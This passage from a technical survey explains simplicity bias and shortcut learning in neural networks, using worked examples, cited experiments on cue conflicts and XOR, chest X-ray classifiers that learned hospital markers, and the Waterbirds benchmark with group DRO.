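Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that simplicity explains the success. They argue that theorems in the classical theory link the low capacity of a whole class of rules to generalisation, whatever the world is like. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual rule, which also depends on the language used to describe it. Bounds like Wilson's are tight only if a rule that is short in the chosen code fits the data, which is an assumption about the data. In their view, the respected name "Occam's razor" obscures this assumption.

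They are right about what the inequality proves, since it holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives its shortest descriptions to bizarre rules. But Goldblum and colleagues found evidence for the assumption when they showed that the labels of real image collections compress well. Simplicity bias is therefore a good explanation of why networks succeed on such data, though it gives no general reason to believe the simpler of two rules.

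### What the bias guarantees

Wilson's inequality limits the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. In the factory that paints its discs red and its squares blue, "red" and "round" are both short rules that fit every label, so both get the same guarantee. The guarantee no longer applies to either rule in a second factory with a different mix of products.

More data can change which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as a compressor that minimises L + N × D. L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a crude rule has L = 100 and D = 0.1, and a better one has L = 1,000 and D = 0. The better rule gives the smaller total only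 when there are more than 9,000 examples. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on modified images of handwritten digits switched features in the order their theory predicts.

But if two rules predict the training labels equally well, D is the same for both, and the shorter rule is still preferred no matter how large N becomes.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Mathematicians can say more about how ReLU networks behave outside the range of their training data. Each unit is linear on either side of a single bend, so the network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The outermost regions are unbounded, and the network continues the same linear function throughout each one. Hein, Xu and their colleagues proved the main consequences, and *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) combines these earlier results with new measurements.

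One of their networks learned x² from samples between −1 and 4, and its error within that range never exceeded 0.27. Suppose the last straight piece of such a network passes through the correct value of 16 at x = 4 with the correct slope of 8. At x = 10 it gives 16 + 8 × 6 = 64 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives 784 instead of 10,000. More samples between −1 and 4 would help the network place its bends better there, but the last piece would still continue as a straight line. A network can extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training data are varied enough.

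A ReLU classifier converts a score into a probability, and along most directions away from the training data that score keeps rising or falling in a straight line. In a yes/no task, a score of 10 already means 99.995 per cent confidence, so the classifier can be almost certain about an input that resembles nothing in its training set. This result concerns inputs with extreme numerical values, though. Pixel values have a fixed range, and a photograph of a red square is unusual only in its combination of features, so we can't use the straight-line argument to predict how a network will label it.

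### Simple for the network

A rule that is simple for a network may not be the one the trainer meant, because simplicity depends on the network's architecture, the format of its input and what it has already learned. The small Inception network and the fully connected network in the table had similar numbers of parameters, and both fitted the same 50,000 true labels perfectly. But the Inception network classified 86 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the fully connected network. Since the labels were the same, the difference came from the architectures.

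Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way shows the effect of the input format. No information is lost, and the task is as easy as before for a fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours. An Inception network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, so an edge is no longer simple for it once the edge's pixels are scattered across the image. The complexity measure in the seven-input experiment also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge.

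Earlier training has a similar effect. In Marty and colleagues' formula, L depends on the learner, because a learner with relevant knowledge can describe a rule in fewer bits. "Human smile" might take only a few more bits than "smile shape" for a network that already represents people and faces, but many more for a network that starts from raw pixels.

Some researchers have concluded that trainers should distrust simple solutions to hard problems. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes using a deliberately small network as a check. If it does well on a task that engineers have failed to solve for decades, it has probably found a superficial feature. Marty and colleagues describe a case where this advice would backfire. They added small watermarks to digit images, and the watermarks helped predict the labels but would be unreliable elsewhere. Using the watermarks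 required memorising many separate patterns, so their theory predicts that simplicity bias will make a network rely on the digit's shape until the training set is large enough to make the watermarks worth learning.

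## Two features that both predict the label: which one is learned

To find out which features a network learns most easily, researchers train it on data in which two features both predict the label, then test it on inputs where the features predict different labels. The training data lacked these disambiguating examples, and the network's answers to them show which feature it uses.

### Dax or fep

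*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) uses a version of this test taken from psychology. Each object is green or purple, and is either a diamond or a circle. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. A learner trains on one of three sets of objects and then has to name a green circle, which none of the sets contains.

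| Training set | Green diamond | Purple circle | Purple diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | dax | fep | not shown |
| Zero shot | dax | not shown | fep |
| Partial exposure | dax | fep | fep |

In the cue-conflict set, colour and shape fit the labels equally well, so the name a learner gives the green circle shows which feature the learner favours. Earlier studies found that people tend to apply a new name to objects of the same shape, so Dasgupta and her co-authors expected people to say "fep". In the zero-shot set, every object is a diamond, so only colour can explain the labels.

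The partial-exposure set rules out shape alone as the rule, because it contains diamonds of both kinds. But "green things are daxes" and "green diamonds are daxes" both fit the examples, and they classify the green circle differently. A learner that uses as few features as possible will adopt the colour rule. A learner that compares the new object with remembered examples has no clear answer, since the green circle has the colour of a dax and the shape of a fep. Psychologists call this second way of generalising exemplar-based.

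The researchers repeated the test with film reviews. The intended feature was whether a review was positive or negative, and the competing feature was whether it contained the word "film". They trained a small text network on three of the four combinations, or on two of them, and measured how often it judged the sentiment correctly in the missing combination:

| Training set | Accuracy on the missing combination |
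|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so in the cue-conflict case the network followed the word rather than the sentiment about four times out of five. The zero-shot score shows that the network could judge sentiment well in reviews containing a word it had never seen. In the partial-exposure set, only sentiment still accounted for the labels. Accuracy was only ten points higher than in the cue-conflict case, because "film" appeared only in reviews of one sentiment and the network used that too.

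This complicates the advice to add disambiguating examples. An example can eliminate the rule "use the spurious feature alone" and still leave a rule that mixes both features. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. When the training set included blond women but no blond men, the network classified 60 per cent of blond men correctly. When they removed the blond women as well, it classified 75 per cent correctly. The drop in accuracy also disappeared when the training set had the same correlation between the two features but contained different combinations of them. A trainer therefore needs to know which combinations are missing, and can't tell this from the strength of the correlation.

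### Predictivity and availability

Networks can completely ignore a feature that they are able to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built inputs from several blocks of numbers, with each block predicting the label. They ranked the blocks by how many straight pieces a classifier's decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that block alone. One data set had a block that needed one piece and several that needed five, and another had a block that needed five and several that needed seven.

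After training, the researchers scrambled some of the blocks in the test inputs so that these no longer predicted the label. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Scrambling the simplest block reduced the AUC to 0.5, no better than guessing, while scrambling all the other blocks left it at a perfect 1.0. The result held for three types of network, and adding more of the complex blocks did not change it.

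Whether a feature counts as simple depends on the alternatives. Networks were able to learn the five-piece feature in both cases, but they ignored it when a one-piece feature was present and relied on it exclusively when the alternatives needed seven pieces.

Counting straight pieces works for artificial data but is hard to apply to photographs, and researchers have proposed several other measures of simplicity. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) examined which features image networks learn first. According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), Hermann and Lampinen counted as simple the features that a linear classifier can most easily read from the network's internal activity before training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes similar experiments with objects in ten colours,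 ten textures and ten shapes. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines a simple feature, for networks with one hidden layer, as one that depends on only a few directions in the input.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a feature instead of choosing between these measures. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use the feature. A small watermark that appears on every photograph of a horse and on no others is perfectly predictive but may have low availability.

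They generated data in which they could independently vary a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They found that a network may rely on the less predictive feature because it is easier to extract. In images, changing how much of the picture the background filled, its colour or the fineness of its pattern affected whether the network used the background as a shortcut.

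### A linear model with two features

A small calculation shows how availability can decide which feature is learned. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and give every input two features, x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Both predict the label perfectly, but x₁ is three times as large. In an image, x₁ could be a patch of nine pixels and x₂ a single pixel of the same brightness, because a vector of nine equal pixels is √9 = 3 times as long as one pixel.

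The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers with its sign. Both weights start at zero. At each step, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. After any amount of training, for some positive number c,

w₁ = 3c and w₂ = c, so the score is 9cy + cy = 10cy.

The first weight is three times the second, but x₁ contributes nine times as much to the score as x₂ because the larger weight also multiplies the larger feature. If the features disagree, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the score is 9c − c = 8c, which is positive, so the model follows x₁. It does so in every conflict, and training longer or adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change this.

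If training aims for scores of exactly +1 and −1, any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the labels perfectly, including w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which ignore x₁. Gradient descent reaches w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1 because it starts from zero and changes each weight in proportion to its feature.

The larger feature can dominate at first even if it is less reliable. Suppose x₂ always matches the label but x₁ matches it only 90 per cent of the time. The first step then changes w₁ in proportion to 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 and w₂ in proportion to 1. When the features disagree, x₁ contributes 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 and x₂ contributes 1. More generally, if x₁ matches the label on a share p of examples, it outweighs x₂ when they disagree after the first step if 9 × (2p − 1) is greater than 1, or p is above about 56 per cent.

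In this version, training eventually corrects the model, because relying on x₁ now causes errors. With the squared-error loss, the weights end at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Training reduces the error along two independent directions, at speeds given by the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products between the features. The eigenvalue is 9.66 for a direction made up mostly of x₁ and 0.34 for the direction that shifts weight from x₁ to x₂. The model therefore corrects its reliance on x₁ about 29 times more slowly than it developed that reliance.

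### Why the early lead can last

This calculation extends to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of features. The error along each direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is the eigenvalue of that direction. The network therefore learns directions with large eigenvalues first.

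Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied the kernel to clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. They proved that, in linear networks, the directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin. The network therefore learns a shortcut quickly when most of the training set shares it.

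They also calculated how much influence the shortcut still has after training. In a simple case, the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. A cluster with a share π of the examples then gets a final weight of size π/(σ² + π), where σ² measures how widely examples scatter around their centres. With σ² = 1, clusters holding 90 and 10 per cent of the data get weights of 0.47 and 0.09. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. So the large cluster's advantage shrinks as the examples within each cluster become more alike, and almost disappears when they are nearly identical.

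Lim and her co-authors tested a pretrained image network on photographs of birds and celebrities. They measured availability by how closely a set of labels aligned with the kernel's leading directions, and labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's mistakes, so its predictions were expected to match them, and the higher availability is the informative result. In another test, they enlarged a patch on handwritten digits from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, and its availability rose with its size, as the nine-pixel example would suggest.

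Most classifiers train with a logistic loss rather than squared error, which makes the correction even slower. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied a task like telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In their simplest version, shape always gives the right answer and the background usually does. A linear classifier trained forever would ignore the background. But the first step gives the background some weight, and the gradients shrink as the classifier's predictions become more confident, so later steps remove that weight very slowly. The background's contribution relative to shape's falls roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving its value at t = 1,000 therefore takes until about t = 1,000,000, because ln 1,000,000 is twice ln 1,000.

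Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. They then duplicated the images in the first copy until it was ten times the size of the second. Although this introduced no new images, networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the added feature than networks trained without the duplicates.

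In real image data they found a second cause, which would persist even with unlimited training. A classifier needs larger weights to separate a large set of varied images than a small set. If it uses the background to classify most images, its other weights only have to handle the few exceptions, so they can be small. Training with a logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes with the smallest weights, so the classifier keeps using the background.

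Some researchers have therefore tried to stop networks from maximising the margin. Lim and colleagues showed that this can't fully solve the problem. When they penalised large outputs strongly enough, a linear network trained with the logistic loss approached the solution that squared error gives, which can also depend on the shortcut. According to both papers, shortcuts have more than one cause. But the proofs in both concern linear models, and Lim and colleagues caution that a direction's eigenvalue is not always a good guide to its influence after training.

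### When the intended feature is a combination

Often, no linear model can use the intended feature. A standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is positive when the first two numbers differ. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label on all but a small share λ of examples.

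Each of the first two numbers agrees with the label exactly half the time, so neither is useful alone. They help a unit in the network only once it combines both. The third number helps from the first step, as x₁ did in the linear model.

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained in the ordinary way on fresh batches of examples. They proved that, by the end of the training period they studied, the network is right on almost every example where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on almost every example where it disagrees. In their proof, the shortcut first grows exponentially fast. Once it gives confident correct answers on most examples, the gradients shrink and the XOR feature stays small. This happens even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

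The theorem requires exceptions to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network eventually learns XOR as well, in separate units, and keeps the shortcut in the others.

Paren tested harder combinations. In his data, each feature is a string of d bits, and its value is the parity of about half of those bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. XOR is the parity of two bits. The network isn't told which positions matter. With d = 8 there are 70 possible sets of four positions, and with d = 16 there are 12,870 possible sets of eight, so lengthening the string lowers the feature's availability. Making the feature disagree with the label on a chosen share of examples lowers its predictivity.

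Paren trained a plain fully connected network and a small transformer. In one experiment, the first feature varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50 to 100 per cent accuracy, while the second had 8 bits and was 85 per cent accurate. With at least 80,000 training examples, both networks learned to use the more accurate feature in every case.

This seems to contradict the XOR theorem, in which the shortcut dominates despite plentiful data. The likely reason is that the less reliable of Paren's two features was wrong on at least 15 per cent of examples, whereas in the theorem such exceptions almost disappear.

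The networks did worse when several weak features competed with one strong feature. Paren combined five features that were each right 60 per cent of the time with a sixth that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted about 99.9 per cent of the training labels, but when the weak features had four or six bits, they struggled to use the strong feature once it had ten bits or more.

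Transformers did better with unreliable features, while fully connected networks did better with long ones. Paren warns against treating this as a fair comparison, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with different settings.

### The amount of data that favours the intended feature

If the intended feature is more reliable than the shortcut, a larger training set makes a network more likely to learn the intended feature, but a very large one can have the opposite effect. Marty and colleagues explain both effects with a compression theory, in which a network learns the rule with the smallest L + N × D, where L is the length of the rule and N × D is the penalty for its errors on N examples.

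Suppose the examples come from several sources, such as different hospitals, and a model could learn any of three rules. A spurious rule uses an easy feature that is often wrong. A robust rule uses the intended feature and makes a few errors. A third rule also identifies each example's source and uses that source's peculiarities. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the theory.

| Rule | L (bits) | D (bits per label) | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 50,000 | Total for 500,000 |
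|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 100 | 0.25 | 350 | 12,600 | 125,100 |
| Robust | 1,100 | 0.05 | 1,150 | 3,600 | 26,100 |
| Source-specific | 11,100 | 0 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 |

The robust rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the spurious rule but saves 0.2 bits per label, so it has the smaller total after 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 examples. The source-specific rule takes another 10,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.05 bits per label, so it has the smallest total after 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 examples. The robust rule has the smallest total only between 5,000 and 200,000 examples. A network trained on 500,000 examples would do best on new examples from the same hospitals and might fail at a new hospital.

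Marty and his co-authors tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with added colour. The task was to say whether a digit was below 5. The images came from two artificial sources, one with green low digits and red high digits, and the other with the colours reversed.

In the first experiment, three-quarters of the images came from one source, so a rule based on colour was right 75 per cent of the time, while a rule based on the digit's shape was always right. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape instead.

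In the second experiment, half the images came from each source, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so that shape was right only 85 per cent of the time, and matched the colours to the flipped labels. Each image had a watermark along its edge that identified its source, with 50 different patterns per source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source and combine it with colour to get every label right. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate training-set sizes, and less at larger ones as they began to use the watermarks.

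The researchers repeated these experiments with different noise levels and numbers of watermarks. The training-set sizes at which the networks switched features closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. But the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

This is strong evidence that the trade-off is real, at least in the small fully connected networks the researchers used. The theory doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. To estimate L for each feature, the researchers trained the same kind of network on that feature alone and measured how many examples it needed. The theory uses those measurements to predict what a network learns when both features are present.

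It also assumes that training continues until the network has learned what it can from the data. Paren trained a transformer on a single parity feature of 18 bits for 10,000 steps. With 8,000 examples, it classified 76 per cent of new inputs correctly. With 80,000 examples, it did no better than guessing (50 per cent), even on its training data. After 100,000 steps on the larger set, it scored perfectly. So with more data, a network may need longer training to learn a complex feature.

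### Does random sampling help?

Networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of training examples. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this randomness reduces reliance on shortcuts. In their experiments on Colored MNIST, networks learned colour before the digit. Smaller batches reduced the networks' reliance on colour, while random noise in the pixels increased it.

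One theory treats training examples as players in a game, each able to push the network towards the shortcut or the intended feature. Under this theory, training on the full data set favours the shortcut in the long run, while training on small batches favours the intended feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that stochastic gradient descent can produce a network that relies on the shortcut. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains one part that detects the shortcut and another that detects the intended feature, and ask which one training will strengthen. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem, the network instead has to develop both detectors from random weights, and the growth of the shortcut detector keeps the other from developing. The theorem also requires batches much larger than the number of inputs, which leaves little of the randomness that Li and colleagues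 think is helpful. Small batches may therefore help a network that has begun to learn the intended feature, but neither paper shows that they will make a network start learning it.

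## Birds, backgrounds and X-rays: image classifiers that used the wrong feature

A chest X-ray contains many signs of where it was taken. Technicians place metal letters in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side, and scanners from different makers process the picture differently. A network can use these signs to predict a diagnosis, even though they have nothing to do with disease, because hospitals differ in how many sick patients they see.

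### A classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

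A network may score lower at a new hospital simply because the cases there are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut. The stronger clue was that the network scored higher on the combined images than on those from either hospital alone, where it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This happened because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH. In the combined collection, 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80 per cent of those without came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no information about the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

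The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two sources. The metal letters helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent confidence.

To test whether the pneumonia classifier used this information, the researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of all patients had pneumonia, but they varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

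| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, knowing the hospital didn't help predict the label, and the network did as well on the Indiana X-rays as on those from the training hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it scored higher on X-rays from the training hospitals and lower on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores in the last column are imprecise, but the gap between the two scores was statistically significant in all four cases with unequal rates.

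Training and using a classifier at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a classifier could use the department to help predict it. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different makers and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

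### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a data set from 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second data set from two collections from the same region of Spain and expected it to contain fewer shortcuts.

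Networks trained on either data set did almost perfectly on held-out images from it and much worse on the other. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so the networks lost about 47 and 60 per cent of their advantage over the 0.5 expected from guessing. Simpler networks showed the same drop. So did networks tested on Spanish images relabelled so that only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

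DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find out which features the networks had learned:

- **Saliency maps** estimate how much each pixel affects a network's answer. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.
- **Image-generating networks** learned to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. They changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.
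- **Swapping the markers** between a positive and a negative X-ray tested the suspicion directly. In one pair, the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which moved the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost exactly a half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

The swap is the most convincing of the three because it changes one feature and measures how the answer changes. A saliency map can highlight the right region even when the network uses the wrong feature within it. *Mask of Truth*, which blanked out parts of medical images, warns of this in photographs of the eye. In its tests, the accuracy figures showed shortcuts in chest X-rays but nothing unusual in glaucoma detection.

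Better data collection can remove some of these differences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such checks find only the shortcuts that researchers think to look for.

### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

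Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They distinguished three kinds of rule. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on held-out examples from the same source but fails under more demanding conditions. The intended rule works in all three settings.

Even a test at a new hospital may miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in both of their data sets, so the networks' remaining success on new data may also have come partly from a shortcut.

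Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, and the drain is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that looks for drains might score well at any hospital that treats the condition, yet miss undiagnosed patients, whom it could help most. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a chest X-ray network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

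Pedersen and colleagues repeated the comparison with MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from medical images and reports. A simple classifier trained on its image features scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. They still saw signs of a shortcut in how the classifier's confidence changed across the network's layers. But this evidence is weak because the drain labels for images without a collapsed lung came from another network. The researchers checked five of these images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

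### Current medical models

Developers now build many medical classifiers on foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge image collections. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) reported in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* that ten foundation models for microscope images of tissue all strongly encoded the medical centre that supplied the image. The centre was easier to predict from the models' features than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 such models, in which none was fully robust to differences between centres, though models trained on more data tended to do better.

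*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a network can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information for diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues have evidence that classifiers built on foundation models do use it. When the classifiers mistook one cancer for another, the errors were traceable to images of the other cancer from the same hospital.

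The evidence in Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, is harder to interpret. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention heads to combine information from them. One of the 144 heads in a standard model focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 62 per cent of 200 chest X-rays. Digitally painting over the text shifted the head's attention towards the lungs. But when the researchers switched off this head in a diagnostic classifier, the prediction changed for 4.9 per cent of the X-rays on which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2 per cent of the others. When they switched off two more heads, these figures rose to 9.8 and 11.7 per cent.

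Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing three heads isn't enough because other parts of the network also carry the information about the text. That is possible, but the results would be the same if the classifier didn't use the text at all. The head also came from a network trained on everyday photographs, so its response to lettering may have nothing to do with diagnosis.

Editing the X-ray itself gives clearer evidence. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while largely preserving the rest of the patient's anatomy. When they added one disease to X-rays with no findings, every model they tested also raised its predictions for diseases they hadn't added. ElixrB, a foundation model, was the most affected. Ark+ was the least affected, but it still treated a lung mass as a sign of every other condition. The tool sometimes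 enlarged the heart when it was only meant to add a different disease, so some of these increases may have been correct.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. The edited images are disambiguating examples because they separate diseases that often occur together in patients. Compared with a similar network trained only on real images, the new network had a higher AUC for every disease in internal tests and for five of six in external tests.

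### Networks that differ only by chance

Which feature a network learns can depend on luck as well as on the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of networks that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Fifty copies of a standard image network all scored close to 76 per cent on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, which the researchers used as one of their stress tests, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points.

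Networks that grade eye disease showed the same pattern. They scored similarly on ordinary held-out images but differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A clinic choosing between them by held-out accuracy could not tell which would work best with that camera.

D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification, because the training data, training method and held-out score together don't determine how the network behaves on other kinds of data. But the features in a pixelated photograph don't point to different labels, so this test can't show which features the fifty networks used.

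### Waterbirds

Researchers often use the Waterbirds data set to measure reliance on a known shortcut. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the sea. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a duck, or a landbird. The bird is the intended feature and the background is the spurious one. For each kind of bird, 95 per cent of the training images have a matching background.

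| Group | Training images | Answer based on the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |

A classifier that looks only at the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95 per cent, but its accuracy would be zero in two of the four groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, alongside the average. In the test set, each kind of bird appears on each background in half of its images, so there are enough unusual combinations to measure accuracy on them reliably.

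Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training images. This average is the sum of p_g × L_g over the four groups, where L_g is the average loss in group g and p_g is that group's share of the training data. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of the data, so they have little influence on the average.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the network parameters θ that solve

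min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

The algorithm makes the largest of the four group losses as small as possible. It gives each group a weight q_g. After each batch, it multiplies the sampled group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a small positive number, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each training step counts a group's loss in proportion to its weight. If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays at 2 while another's stays at 0, then after 100 updates to each, the first group's weight has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to the second's. As the network improves on a difficult group, that group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

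Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives, with and without a strong penalty on large network weights.

| Objective | Penalty on large weights | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group loss | ordinary | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Average loss | strong | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group loss | strong | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The average in this table weights each group by its share of the training data, so it can be 97.3 per cent even when accuracy on one group is 60 per cent. The strong penalty mattered because a large network can memorise the few exceptions. Once it labels all the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero in every group, and group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. The penalty stops the network from fitting every image perfectly, so the training objective determines which errors are reduced.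 With the ordinary objective, the network had low accuracy on the rare groups, whereas with group DRO it had to learn features that worked for them too.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies a gull in a forest may not have learned what a gull looks like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the forest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested these explanations in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, then tested them on images of birds with the background removed. The networks' accuracy on these images was far higher than their worst-group accuracy, so they had learned features of the birds as well as the backgrounds.

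An image network usually ends with a linear layer, which multiplies each feature computed by the earlier layers by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the score is 1 × bird + 2 × background, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A gull in a forest scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. If the weights change to 1 and 0, the same gull scores +1 and is classified as a waterbird, although the earlier layers compute the same features.

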